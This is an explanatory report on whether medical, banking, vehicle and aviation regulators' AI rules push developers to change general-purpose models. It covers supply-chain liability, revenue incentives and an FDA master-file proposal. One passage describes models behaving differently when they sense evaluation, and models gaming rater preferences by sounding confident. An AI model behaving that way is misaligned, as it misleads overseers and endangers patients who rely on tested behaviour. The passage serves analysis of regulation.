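# Do sector regulators' AI rules change how general-purpose AI models are built?

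## Whom the sector rules bind, and what would count as spillover

Developers train a general-purpose AI model on broad data so that it can serve as the base for many products. Regulators often call it a foundation model. Few companies can afford to train one. Many more rent or download these models and use them, and some of them work in fields that governments have supervised for decades, such as medicine, banking, cars and aviation. Each field has its own authority, called a sector regulator, with its own rules about safety and evidence.

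Sector regulators' AI rules mostly bind the firm that uses the model or sells a product containing it, and rarely the developer that trained it. But to meet its duties, that firm may need the developer to tell it what data went into the model, when the model will change, or how it behaves in tests. If enough customers in supervised industries need the same things, developers might build and release their models differently for everyone. They might also change nothing and leave their customers to comply on their own. Which they do matters for AI safety because sector regulators already have staff, inspectors and legal powers, while law aimed directly at model developers is new.

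### One product and the companies behind it

In a hypothetical emergency department, a nurse dictates a new patient's symptoms and vital signs to a triage assistant. The assistant asks a follow-up question or two, proposes an urgency level, and suggests which patients a doctor should see first. A medical device company designed the assistant and sells it, but did not train the language model inside. It rents the model from another firm, so each time the nurse speaks, the company's software sends text to that firm's servers and gets text back. The example is hypothetical because MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the market uses generative AI (AI that produces new text, images or other content) in a regulated way.

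The model developer is the firm that trained the model and sells access to it. The regulated firm is the device company, whose regulator in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The device company builds software around the model: prompts, filters, fixed rules and human checks. A fixed rule might put every patient with chest pain at the top of the list, whatever the model's output.

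*Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) describes a similar British supply chain. A company makes a tool that checks lung X-rays for cancer, and buys a voice recognition model from another company so that doctors can dictate comments. The medicines regulator assesses the tool for safety. The models inside it are documented in data sheets and model cards, which the company can show to the data protection authority or the hospital inspectorate on request.

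Writers on AI supply chains call the model developer "upstream" and the firms that build on its model "downstream". Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) argue in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that downstream firms that modify a model may lack the access or information to spot the risks they have created, while the upstream developer is unlikely to foresee every modification. Brown makes a similar point about legal duties. Many firms that deploy AI cannot comply with their own duties without information from further up the chain, and they also need a way to report problems to the supplier who can fix them.

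### Where each sector's rules stop

The FDA reviews finished devices. A high-risk device needs premarket approval. A device of low or moderate risk usually goes through a lighter notification if a comparable device is already on sale, and through a separate classification request if none is. Whether a product is a device depends on its intended use, meaning the purpose for which the legally responsible company offers it. The triage assistant analyses an individual patient and recommends what to do, so it clearly falls under the FDA's rules. A general-purpose model has no medical purpose of its own. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for its advisers, therefore describes foundation models as generally not devices, although products built on them may be. It also restates the agency's older position that a device maker using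 bought-in software gives up control of the software's life cycle but keeps the responsibility. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the agency took the same position in its August 2026 discussion paper.

The FDA's manufacturing rules make the same distinction. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 820.1 Scope*, quality-system requirements apply to makers of finished devices, while makers of components are "encouraged to consider" them. The Code's *§ 807.65 Exemptions for device establishments* exempts component makers from registering with the agency, along with makers of general-purpose articles that nobody labels or promotes for medical use. Its examples are chemical reagents and laboratory equipment, but a rented language model fits the description rather well. However, the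 FDA held in *CPG Sec. 300.100 Inspection of Manufacturers of Device Components* (1987) that component makers exempt from registration are still subject to inspection, because the statute counts components as devices. That policy predates language models by decades and leaves open whether a model hosted on someone else's servers is a component.

Banking works differently because supervisors oversee the firm rather than a product. Examiners look at how a bank runs itself, including how it chooses and monitors suppliers. Under the Federal Reserve's *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, which three US agencies issued together in June 2023, a bank remains just as responsible for work it hands to a third party. If a supplier won't share information, the bank should document what is missing, and then look for other evidence, add its own controls, or consider a different supplier.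 All of these steps fall to the bank, and the guidance does not have the force of law over banks or their suppliers. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also issued jointly, is addressed to banks too and excludes generative AI from its scope.

US banking agencies are an exception here too, because they can examine the work a third party does for a bank and, if necessary, take enforcement action against the third party. But these powers cover the service provided to the bank, and would be hard to extend to how a developer trains a model that it sells to everyone.

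The United States and Europe regulate vehicle safety differently. The US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), explained in a letter about seat covers that it does not approve or certify vehicles. It issues safety standards, manufacturers certify their own products, and the agency periodically tests some of them. Under the U.S. Code (2011), a carmaker counts as the manufacturer of any original equipment that was in the vehicle when the first buyer took delivery, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 573.5 Defect and noncompliance responsibility* makes the carmaker responsible for safety defects in that equipment. So if a factory-fitted voice assistant turns out to be a safety defect, the carmaker is responsible even if another company trained the model. European countries use type approval, in which an authority approves a type of vehicle before it goes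 on sale and the manufacturer that holds the approval is responsible for the whole vehicle. Some parts with a fixed function in a vehicle, such as tyres and headlamps, get their own approvals.

Aviation authorities certify both aircraft designs and the airlines that operate them. The US Federal Aviation Administration or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency issues a type certificate for a design once the company responsible has shown, by analysis and test, that it meets the airworthiness requirements. The airline needs a separate operator's certificate, which covers areas such as its procedures, crew training and maintenance arrangements. A general-purpose model could be used in the aircraft's equipment or in the airline's back office, where it might summarise maintenance records. The burden of proof would lie with whoever seeks approval for the design in the first case, and with the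 airline in the second. Aviation law reaches further down the supply chain than the other three, since makers of engines and of some equipment hold approvals themselves. But the developer of a general-purpose model has no reason to apply for one, because unlike those companies it did not set out to make a product for aircraft.

None of the four regimes binds the model developer, and there are decent reasons for that. The same model can help with homework and rank emergency patients, but only the second use can kill someone, and a health regulator understands that setting. The regulator also needs someone to hold to account, and it can reach a firm that has a product to sell or a licence to lose. *Global AI Governance*, by Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, makes this argument about whole countries: most have no large model developer within their borders and would struggle to enforce rules against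 one abroad, but they can enforce rules against the local firms that deploy its models. It also points to a provision of the European Union's AI Act that moves responsibility towards the firm using the model. Under it, a firm that turns a general-purpose AI to a high-risk use, such as medical diagnosis, can take on the heavier duties of a provider.

### What would count as spillover

From here on, spillover means a change in how a developer trains, tests, documents or releases a general-purpose model, caused by a rule that binds the developer's customers. Plenty of compliance work involves no spillover. If the FDA worries that the triage assistant underrates chest pain, the device company can resolve the concern by adding its fixed rule, without involving the model developer. According to Hacker and colleagues, companies in Europe have a legal reason to work this way, because adjusting prompts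 or feeding the model text from an outside database arguably leaves the model unmodified and so keeps the company clear of a provider's obligations.

When surrounding software is not enough, the device company has to ask the developer for help. It might ask for documentation, such as a description of the training data or results on medical questions. It might ask for closer access than ordinary customers get, so that its own staff or an independent tester can evaluate the model. Or it might ask for a behavioural guarantee, for instance that the same symptoms will produce the same urgency level next month, or that the model will never invent a lab result.

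What the developer does in response can be a small thing or a large one, and a claim that "regulation changed the model" is useless without knowing which. Three strengths are worth keeping apart:

1. The developer hands over existing paper. It sends the device company a model card or a security audit that it had already written for other purposes. The only thing that changes is who has a copy.
2. The developer changes its release or support process. It keeps an old version running for longer, warns customers before an update, or sets up a way for outsiders to run tests. The model itself is the same as before, but the developer now runs its business differently.
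3. The developer changes training, or the model's behaviour, for everyone. It might train the model to admit uncertainty on clinical questions because device makers need that, and then a student who asks about a headache gets the more careful model too.

Some cases don't fit neatly into one of these categories. A developer might train a special medical version of its model and sell it only to device companies. That version's training has changed, but the model everyone else uses has not, so the case belongs with the changes to release and support. New documentation can also be hard to classify. If a device company's request leads the developer to run a safety test it had never run before, the change in testing matters more than the resulting document, and the test may reveal problems.

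### Properties of the model itself

Sector regulators mostly ask about performance, such as how often the triage assistant gets the urgency level right and for which patients. An alignment-relevant property, by contrast, is a trait of the model itself that bears on whether it pursues what its developers and users intend.

A model can have faults that don't come from a lack of medical knowledge, and a bigger test of that knowledge might miss them. One is a lack of honesty towards evaluators. Suppose the model picks up cues that it is probably being tested (researchers call this evaluation awareness) and answers more cautiously than it does on a busy night shift. The device company's results would accurately record what happened in the trial but mislead people about how the model behaves in the hospital. Another fault is gaming the training objective. Suppose the developer trained the model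 on ratings from doctors, who tended to rate confident answers highly. The model may have learned to sound sure, which is easier than being right.

These traits come from training and are present in every product that uses the model. The device company can put checks around them but can't easily remove them, and often can't see them. Spillover would therefore matter most for these traits, which a regulator who looks only at the finished device is least able to address.

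### Why timing proves little

Suppose a health regulator publishes a paper on model updates in the autumn, and in the spring a large developer promises customers six months' notice before it retires any model. The timing alone would not show that the paper led to the promise. Customers outside health care, such as games studios, also want notice so that their products don't break overnight. The developer might also be matching a rival that already offers notice, or its lawyers might want a record that customers had fair warning in case of a lawsuit.

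Some laws also bind developers directly. Williams and colleagues note that the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to make documentation available to certain users. If the triage company receives a thick technical file next year, the developer may have produced it because of that Act rather than a medical rule. By early 2025, several developers had also published their own risk-management frameworks, which address the dangers of very capable models rather than the needs of any one industry.

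A developer's statement that it made a change because of the sector rule is better evidence than timing, and so is a document laid out to match the sections of a regulator's form. A feature that only supervised customers receive is also good evidence, but it works best for the weaker forms of spillover. When a developer changes training for everyone, no customers are left without the change for comparison, so the form of spillover that matters most is also the one whose cause is hardest to establish.

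If no device on the market yet uses generative AI in a regulated way, then whatever developers have done for medicine so far was for customers who hope to sell such a device, or for hospitals using products outside the FDA's device rules. The US banking agencies excluded generative AI from their model-risk guidance in April 2026, so if that guidance had been changing developers' behaviour, the pressure should have eased since. This is an imperfect test, because the agencies still expect banks to choose suitable controls for such tools themselves. Some spillover may also go unseen, because much of what a developer agrees to do for a bank or a device maker is in confidential contracts.

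## When a customer's legal duty changes a supplier's product

The device company behind the triage assistant can't pass its legal duties to the model developer, so it can only ask for help. The developer will usually help only if the commercial benefit exceeds the cost.

The developer could agree, and change the model or service that all its customers use. It could make a separate version for customers in supervised industries, with its own settings or contract terms, but this would be only a weak form of spillover. Or it could refuse, which would leave the device company to write more software around the model, find another developer or drop the product.

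The choice depends partly on the revenue at stake, which is what these customers pay multiplied by the share who would leave if the developer refused. Few will leave if every rival refuses too. Switching is also harder once the assistant is on sale, because a new model means new tests and perhaps another submission to the FDA, so the company's threat to leave is most believable before it has picked a model.

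The developer weighs that revenue against the cost of complying, which includes engineers' time and computing power, and against any annoyance to other customers. The customer may cover some of the cost. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a study of the EU's draft AI Act, Siegmann and Anderljung point out that a developer could charge extra for a model that meets a customer's legal requirements. Both sides would gain if the developer can meet those requirements more cheaply than the customer can.

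The remaining condition is whether the developer can limit the change to the customers who asked for it. This condition matters most for spillover, and the best-known work on it is about countries rather than industries.

### The Brussels effect, with an industry in place of Europe

Companies often follow European Union rules in places where EU law does not apply. The law professor Anu Bradford, in *Exporting Standards* (2014), calls this the Brussels effect. The effect requires a market too large for companies to give up, a regulator able to enforce its rules, and rules stricter than those elsewhere. The rules must also apply to something that can't easily move away, such as consumers rather than capital. The company's conduct or production must also be non-divisible, meaning that legal, technical or economic constraints prevent it from keeping one standard for Europe and another for everyone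 else.

In an interview in *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) said that non-divisibility is the most analytically useful part of her theory, because it explains why companies follow one rule everywhere in some cases and take advantage of laxer rules in others. A merger is non-divisible for legal reasons, because two global companies can't merge in America and stay separate in Europe. Data privacy is often non-divisible for technical reasons, because engineers struggle to separate one market's service from another's. In other cases the company could make two versions, but would lose too much in economies of scale for the second to be worthwhile. Some companies also keep a single standard to protect their brand, since customers elsewhere may resent learning that Europeans get better treatment.

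Most of Bradford's account also applies when the regulated market is medicine or banking instead of Europe, but the pressure on a model developer is weaker. The companies in that account must obey the rule or leave the market, whereas a developer can ignore a medical rule and keep selling to device companies, as long as those companies find another way to comply.

Siegmann and Anderljung analyze divisibility by asking when a company that wants two versions of an AI product has to split, or "fork", its development. If the compliant version needs different training data, the fork comes early, and the company has to train and maintain two models. If a filter or a changed screen is enough, the fork comes late and costs little. Their example of a late fork is Tesla, which cut back Autopilot in Europe with a software update after a 2018 revision of the rules on driver assistance and left its cars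 elsewhere unchanged.

General-purpose models are among the most expensive products to split into separate versions early in development, because the developer spreads one huge training cost over all its customers. A rule that the developer could meet only in training would therefore have a good chance of changing the model for everyone, if the developer chose to comply. But Siegmann and Anderljung also saw that filters, or extra training on top of the finished model, might satisfy a rule without changing the base model. In 2022 they called this largely an empirical question.

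Developers have since shown that they can split a model into separate versions late in development. According to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investor-research firm Sacra, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and only customers in trusted programmes for cybersecurity and life sciences get Mythos. A company that already sells one model in two forms can presumably add a third for hospitals. Siegmann and Anderljung expected that companies that already differentiate their products would tend to respond to a new rule by differentiating further.

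They expected medical device companies to apply new EU requirements worldwide, because these companies tend to make one global product and repeating the studies behind it would be expensive. They expected this to happen less in credit scoring, where firms are mostly national or regional. These forecasts are about the finished product. A device company may well sell the same triage assistant in Boston and Berlin, but the developer can still keep the model inside it separate from the one that helps with homework.

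Documentation is the easiest change to extend to other customers, because once a developer has written it, some will like having it and few will object. It can be just as easy for a developer to prohibit the regulated uses. Siegmann and Anderljung note that OpenAI's guidelines for GPT-3, its language model at the time, barred applications that help decide who gets credit, a job or housing. One draft of the AI Act would have exempted developers who excluded high-risk uses in their instructions, so they could have avoided much of the compliance work by adding a sentence to their terms of use. Siegmann and Anderljung add that developers might reconsider as the market for such uses grows.

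### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. A developer earns $800 million a year from regulated customers. If it refuses a request, customers who bring in 10% of that revenue, or $80 million, will leave. The developer's margin on their business is 50%, so it would lose $40 million a year in profit. The regulated customers make three separate requests, each with $40 million at stake. All costs are annual, and other customers don't care either way.

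| Request | Cost if only the sector gets it | Cost if all customers get it | The developer's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document pack | $3m | $2m | Give it to everyone |
| Frozen version of the model | $15m | $300m | Keep it for the sector |
| Behavioural guarantee | $25m, with filters | $200m, by retraining | Keep it for the sector |

Giving the document pack to every customer is cheaper than restricting it, because the developer would otherwise have to check who qualifies, sign confidentiality agreements and keep a second set of papers up to date. The frozen version is cheaper to restrict, because the developer has to keep old models running for every customer who is promised one. To meet the guarantee, the developer can either put filters around the model for the regulated customers or retrain the model, and filters cost an eighth as much. All three requests are worth granting,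 but only the document pack reaches customers outside the sector.

The rule behind the table uses three amounts: the profit at stake (*S*), the cost of serving the sector alone (*C*<sub>sector</sub>), and the cost of making the change for everyone (*C*<sub>all</sub>). The developer helps if either cost is below *S*. It changes the product for everyone only if *C*<sub>all</sub> is below both *S* and *C*<sub>sector</sub>.

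A bigger sector does not by itself produce spillover. If the regulated revenue were ten times larger, at $8 billion, the profit at stake would rise to $400 million. The developer would then pay for retraining if it had no alternative, but it would choose the $25 million alternative instead. The profit at stake determines whether the developer helps its regulated customers, while the effect on anyone else depends on the gap between the cost of retraining and the cost of the alternative.

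Suppose instead that filters don't work, perhaps because the fault is too subtle for them to catch. The developer can then give the guarantee only by retraining the model. Retraining costs $200 million, five times what the developer stands to lose, so the developer refuses. Even if half of the regulated customers were ready to leave, retraining would only break even. With these numbers, the device company gets nothing, and sector rules don't fix the fault in the model itself, even though spillover would be most useful for faults that surrounding software can't fix.

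Two changes to the assumptions would favour retraining. First, the cost of the sector's version might grow with the sector, as it would if people had to review the model's output. If the $25 million rose in proportion to revenue from regulated customers, it would match the $200 million cost of retraining once those customers were paying $6.4 billion a year. Beyond that point, retraining would be cheaper. Second, other customers might want the same behaviour. If retraining earned the developer an extra $180 million a year from them, its net cost would be $20 million, less than the cost of the filters. But those customers would then have paid for most of the change, so the regulator could claim only a small part of the credit.

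### What real revenue figures do to the result

Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing allow a comparison with actual revenue. Sacra reports that the company had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and estimates that its annual rate had reached $80 billion by the end of October. The invented $800 million would be 1% of that annual rate. The five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of the nine-month revenue. They averaged roughly $1.7 billion each, about twice what the whole invented group pays in a year.

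The share of revenue from medicine, banking, cars or aviation is harder to determine. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) and Sacra break revenue down by customer size, sales channel and payment type rather than by industry. Sacra lists finance and healthcare administration among the areas Anthropic could expand into, which gives the company a reason to please customers it doesn't have yet. If regulated firms supplied a tenth of the revenue, they would be paying $8 billion, as in the larger case above.

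The invented margin is also plausible. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure equaled about 58% of its revenue in the third quarter, and that includes spending for purposes other than serving customers' requests.

Switching looks easy for ordinary customers. Many pay by usage without multiyear commitments, according to Fried, and Sacra describes companies that use both Anthropic and OpenAI and send each task to whichever has the better model. Michael Levine, finance chief of Fireblocks, told Axios, in *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), "You can't make a three- or five-year bet in this space". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, connects Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth to unpopular models, a strong rival and trouble over data retention. The invented 10% could therefore be too low, although a device company with an approved product can't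 move as freely as a software firm. The figure could also fall over time. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* says Anthropic needs to embed itself in customers' operations so that leaving becomes costly.

Other figures in the filings point towards separate arrangements. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, finds that models no more than six months old bring in over 80% of revenue. Because most spending moves quickly to the newest model, a version frozen for years would serve a minority. A developer that retrained a model to support a guarantee might also have to repeat some of the work for the next model. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A bank that buys this way may take its demands to the cloud provider, which already has special contract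 terms for banks, and the developer may never hear of those demands.

Revenue on this scale makes developers more able and more inclined to help regulated customers, but it gives them little reason to change the model for everyone. Developers can also have reasons other than profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company, as a public benefit corporation, must balance shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI and the interests of people its conduct affects. Anthropic might therefore retrain a model at a loss, but it would be doing so because of its own purpose rather than a customer's regulator.

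### Can countries without developers use this leverage?

Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer argue in *Global AI Governance—Part 2*, a post on the Oxford law faculty's blog, that countries without large developers ("deployer states") have more power than they appear to. Building a product on someone else's model takes no more resources than ordinary software development, so the authors expect many competing firms and no dominant one. Such firms can't easily resist or outspend a regulator. They have reason to report rivals who break the rules, and they would also like developers to be regulated, since that would give them safer models and someone to share liability with.

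This account is convincing about power over deployers but less so about power over developers, because the fragmentation that makes deployers easy to regulate also makes them weak customers. Fried reports that 250 customers pay Anthropic $10 million a year or more. A hospital group paying $10 million would be among them, yet it would supply only about one eight-thousandth of Anthropic's revenue at the October rate, so its departure would have little effect on the developer.

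Customers also have few suppliers to choose from. According to a headline in The Information, Anthropic and OpenAI account for 89% of AI start-ups' revenue, a figure that leaves out Google and other established companies. If all the large developers refuse to describe their training data, customers can't punish one by switching to another. But Siegmann and Anderljung observe that a few large companies can also adopt a standard together without any of them falling behind, as Google and Facebook did when they applied a European code on hate speech worldwide.

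Hacker and colleagues largely concede the point, accepting that deployers can't mitigate every risk and that deployer states can influence developers only by cooperating. They propose working through international standards bodies, where each national body usually has one vote. The EU's AI Act already lets companies show compliance by following recognised standards.

Sector regulators could do something similar. If medical regulators in ten countries accepted the same format for describing a model, device companies in all ten would ask developers for the same document. A developer would have to write it only once, and more of its revenue would depend on providing it. A shared standard would make less difference for guarantees about a model's behaviour, because the developer could still meet it with a single filter.

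### When there is no supplier to press

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, so that anyone can download and run the model. A device company that uses such a model may have no contract with the developer and pay it nothing. The developer then has no revenue at stake, so it would be supplying even the $2 million document pack for free.

The device company, however, needs less help. Its version is already frozen, because nobody else can alter the copy on its servers. It can run as many tests as it likes and add its own training. Williams and colleagues note that a firm with the weights may be better able to find and reduce the risks of its own modifications than one that reaches the model through a developer's interface. They also note that the original developer has less oversight of what happens to the model. The company still can't recover facts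 that the developer never published, such as what was in the training data, and it has nobody to sign a guarantee of the model's behaviour.

Many firms instead rent open-weight models from a hosting company. According to Sacra, one American host, Fireworks, offers Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, on servers in the United States and does not retain customers' data. A hospital's lawyers might well ask for both terms, and Fireworks can meet them because both depend on how it runs its servers. But Fireworks did not train the model and may know no more than the hospital about how Moonshot made it.

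Open-weight models also affect developers who keep their weights private, because they give dissatisfied customers an alternative. Sacra already counts them as a source of pressure on Anthropic's business. A bank that can't get a stable version of a closed model can download an open one and keep it unchanged for years, which gives closed developers more reason to offer stable versions. The pressure is weaker when the bank wants a description of the training data or a promise about behaviour, since the open model may come with neither.

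## Documentation: what device makers need and what model developers disclose

Documents should be the easiest thing for a device company to get from a model developer. If sector rules can't get developers to provide them, they are unlikely to get developers to do anything harder. Medicine is a good test case because the FDA has described the problem in writing and proposed a way around it.

### What a submission has to show

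The company that makes the triage assistant needs the FDA's permission to sell it. If a comparable device is already on sale, the company has to show that the assistant is at least as safe and effective. Otherwise, it has to give the agency reasonable assurance that the assistant is safe and effective for its intended use.

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on what a submission for a device that uses AI should contain. It has chapters on labelling, risk assessment, data management, model description and development, validation, and performance monitoring. The company can do much of this without the model developer's help. It can have doctors check the assistant's urgency levels on a few thousand past cases, compare the results for older and younger patients, and write the instructions for nurses. But it can't say which data the developer collected, which patients those data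 represent, or how the developer trained the model.

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) pointed out that the draft does not directly address third-party or open-source foundation models, or the practical limits on disclosing where data came from. The draft makes most sense for a company that trained its own model on a known collection of data, such as scans used to train a tumour detector. Such a company can supply all the requested information from its own records.

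The missing information also affects the device company's own tests. If the company tests the assistant on published case reports, the model may already have been trained on those reports, including the diagnoses, so a high score could reflect memorization more than skill. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a commentary from a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, warns that a public benchmark can end up in a model's training set without anyone noticing. Only the developer knows what the training data contains, but the device company can lower the risk by testing on unpublished hospital records.

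One way companies manage with less documentation is to collect whatever the model developer has made public. Innolitics' *FDA Strategy for Foundation Models, Gen AI, LLMs, AI Scribes, and Beyond* reproduces a pre-submission, a set of questions a company sends the FDA before it applies. The pre-submission describes the foundation model's training and includes an inventory of training data cards. This approach works only if the developer has published such material.

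Device makers can also limit what the model decides. If fixed rules make the medical decision, the company has less to explain about how somebody else trained the model. According to Innolitics, the FDA cleared an UpDoc product in December 2025 that uses a language model for the conversation, on top of a fixed protocol. But a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA has not yet authorised any generative AI device, so the government presumably doesn't count UpDoc's product as one.

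### The file that the FDA proposed

On 18 August 2026 the FDA's device centre published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions, and invited comments until 19 October under docket FDA-2026-N-7874. The paper is neither guidance nor draft guidance, and the agency deliberately left open whether it has the legal authority to do what the paper describes. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, thinks the ideas for reviewing devices before sale fit existing processes, while some of the ideas for monitoring them after sale may need new powers.

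Formal policy could be months or years away. Covington notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, years before the main guidance. But the agency can make policy one product at a time. It accepted the first plans for pre-agreed changes to AI devices in 2020, several years before Congress authorised such plans. A new kind of file could start the same way, with one willing developer and one device.

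In its proposal, the FDA identified device companies' limited visibility into third-party models as one of the risks, according to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS). Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that the model can determine what a device refuses to answer and how it formats its output, while the device company may have little access to proprietary information about the model.

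The suggested remedy is a Foundation Model Device Master File. A master file is a confidential file that a supplier lodges with a regulator so that customers can refer to it without seeing it. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), either the model's developer or a platform provider, such as a cloud company that hosts the model, could lodge one. Filing would be voluntary. The triage company would ask the file's holder for authorisation and then cite the file in its own submission. An FDA reviewer would read the two together.

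Covington notes that a developer could use a model card, the summary document that many developers already publish, to file. The contents listed in the table below come from Hall Render's and Innolitics' accounts of the paper. The other two columns show how they apply to the triage assistant.

| In the file | What a reviewer could learn | What the developer would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | What kind of system produces the answers | Write down what it knows |
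| Training data provenance | Whether the model may have seen the test cases, and which patients the data cover | Write down what it knows |
| Known failures in health care | Where the device company should test hardest | Collect reports, and perhaps run new tests |
| Results for patient subgroups | Whether the model underrates urgency in some groups | Run new tests, if it has no results |
| Guardrails | Whether the model might refuse a question that a nurse needs to ask | Describe its filters and refusals |
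| Update commitments | Whether today's evidence will still apply next year | Promise notice, and keep the promise |
| Availability of audit logs | Whether anyone could reconstruct what happened on a bad night | Keep records and let customers use them |

Much of this would be the weakest form of spillover, though the promises about updates and logs would be a stronger form. The health tests could matter most, because a developer that had never compared its model's answers across patient groups might find a gap. It might then decide to fix the gap in training for all users, though the file would not require it to fix anything.

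A file also would not authorise the model for any medical use. The FDA would still evaluate the triage company's finished device, with its own settings, users and place of use, "and not the foundation model standing alone", according to the paper as quoted by Innolitics.

Because the file is confidential, the FDA might learn from it that a model tends to miss sepsis in elderly patients without the triage company finding out. The company is legally responsible for the device but may never have tested for this. A similar problem already exists in drug regulation. When the FDA finds a fault in a supplier's master file, it sends the details to the supplier and tells the drug company only that the file is deficient. A device company in that position would have to wait while its supplier and the FDA discussed the fault, without knowing what it was.

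### Why capsule makers file

Brigid Bondoc, a partner at the law firm Morrison Foerster, told MedTech Dive that the proposal resembles the files the FDA uses for drugs. A gel capsule maker may not want to tell its customers what is in its capsules, but the FDA needs to know before it can assess a drug that comes in one, so the maker tells the FDA directly.

Drug master files have worked for decades. The holder gives the FDA a letter of authorisation for each customer, and the agency reads the file when an application refers to it but never approves the file itself. If the holder changes the contents, it has to tell the customers who rely on them. Since 2012, a maker of an active ingredient has had to pay the FDA a fee the first time a generic drug application refers to its file. The FDA's device centre runs a similar programme, in which suppliers can file details of components, materials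 and manufacturing sites.

These suppliers file because they would lose sales if they didn't. A drug company has to account for its ingredients, so it has almost no use for an ingredient if it can't get the information from a file or another source. Drug companies may also make up most of the supplier's business.

A model developer, by contrast, may have little reason to write a master file. In the invented example of the document pack, the developer would lose $40 million a year in profit if it refused, because regulated customers would leave, but that assumes they need the pack. If the FDA is willing to review the triage assistant without a master file, few device companies will change developers to get one. The profit at stake then falls towards zero, and even a cheap document isn't worth writing. The FDA appears to understand this. In Question 25, according to Innolitics, the agency refers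 to developers' "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary file useful.

The file would also go out of date faster than a capsule maker's. A capsule recipe can stay the same for years, but the leading developers replace their models within months, and each new model would need new test results.

Lawyers might find other reasons to hesitate. Unlike a system card, which a company publishes itself, the file would go to a federal agency, and a false statement to a federal agency can be a crime. Hall Render also lists supported use cases among the file's possible contents, which could be a problem for a company that wants to stay outside device law. A model would lose the exemption for general-purpose articles if its developer labeled or promoted it for medical use. A confidential file arguably does neither, but a cautious developer would want the FDA to confirm that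 before listing "emergency triage" as a supported use.

However, a developer with fifty device companies as customers could submit one file to the FDA instead of answering fifty questionnaires, and only the FDA would see its trade secrets. Innolitics thinks disclosure could set a developer apart, since its customers would have an easier time with reviewers. That would matter most to a company that has not yet chosen a model. Foreign regulators might also accept the same file. Michelle Tarver, the device centre's director, said in the FDA's announcement that the approach could become a model for regulators worldwide.

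The agency could encourage developers to file without requiring it, for example by asking device companies for less testing when they can cite a good file and more when they can't. A missing file would then cost device companies money, giving them a reason to prefer developers who had filed.

The record so far is discouraging. Innolitics reports that the FDA's minutes of a 2024 meeting include a suggestion to use the existing master file programme for a foundation model inside another company's device. Developers have therefore had this option for at least two years, and the agency is still asking how to encourage them to use it.

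### What the comments asked for

By early November the docket held more than 500 comments, and their advice differed widely, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, describes the commenters as patients, care providers and medical technology firms.

Model developers had at least indirect input through a letter that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), the country's largest business federation, sent on 19 October. The letter draws on feedback from foundation model providers, device makers and health systems. The Chamber supports scaling evidence to risk, but wants clear criteria and worked examples so that companies with similar devices face similar burdens. It objects to the FDA's plan to assess a device's "competency", somewhat as a medical school assesses a doctor. It would prefer the agency to test whether the device performs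 particular clinical tasks reliably under defined conditions, using standards developed with industry.

This advice would suit model developers, because if most of the evidence comes from testing the finished triage assistant on its intended tasks, the device company can produce it without learning much about the model's training. The advice is also reasonable, since a patient is affected by what the device does, whatever the training data contained. But a test covers only the situations testers thought to include. A list of known failures from the developer would help them decide what to include, and knowing what was in the training data would help them judge whether a good score is meaningful.

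Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the devices' safety and performance, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. "Developers" here means the companies that make the devices. The company that makes the triage assistant is poorly equipped in one respect, because it rents the model. The groups' proposal would shift responsibility from providers to the device company, but leave the model supplier's obligations to a private contract between the two companies. It might still help a little, because a device company with more to lose would press its supplier harder.

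The sides had taken similar positions when the FDA asked in 2025 how to monitor AI devices in use, a request that drew over 100 comments. Medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the reporting, and device companies wanted the agency to rely on its existing rules, according to MedTech Dive. This time the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies, urged the FDA to keep rigorous review before sale and strengthen surveillance afterwards, according to a headline from Targeted News Service. Stricter review would give device companies more reason to want model developers' documents, but the device companies would still be responsible for producing the evidence.

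### A disclosure rule for health-record software

Another part of the US health department, its health-IT office, has already tried compulsory disclosure. The office certifies the electronic record systems that hospitals use, and in December 2023 it finalized a rule that added requirements for decision-support tools inside them. If the vendor of a certified system supplies a tool that makes predictions or recommendations from patterns in training data, users must be able to look up 31 facts about the tool, called source attributes. These include its purpose, the uses its maker warns against, how well the training data represent different patients, how the maker tested it for validity and fairness, and how often the maker updates it. The requirement took effect at the start of 2025.

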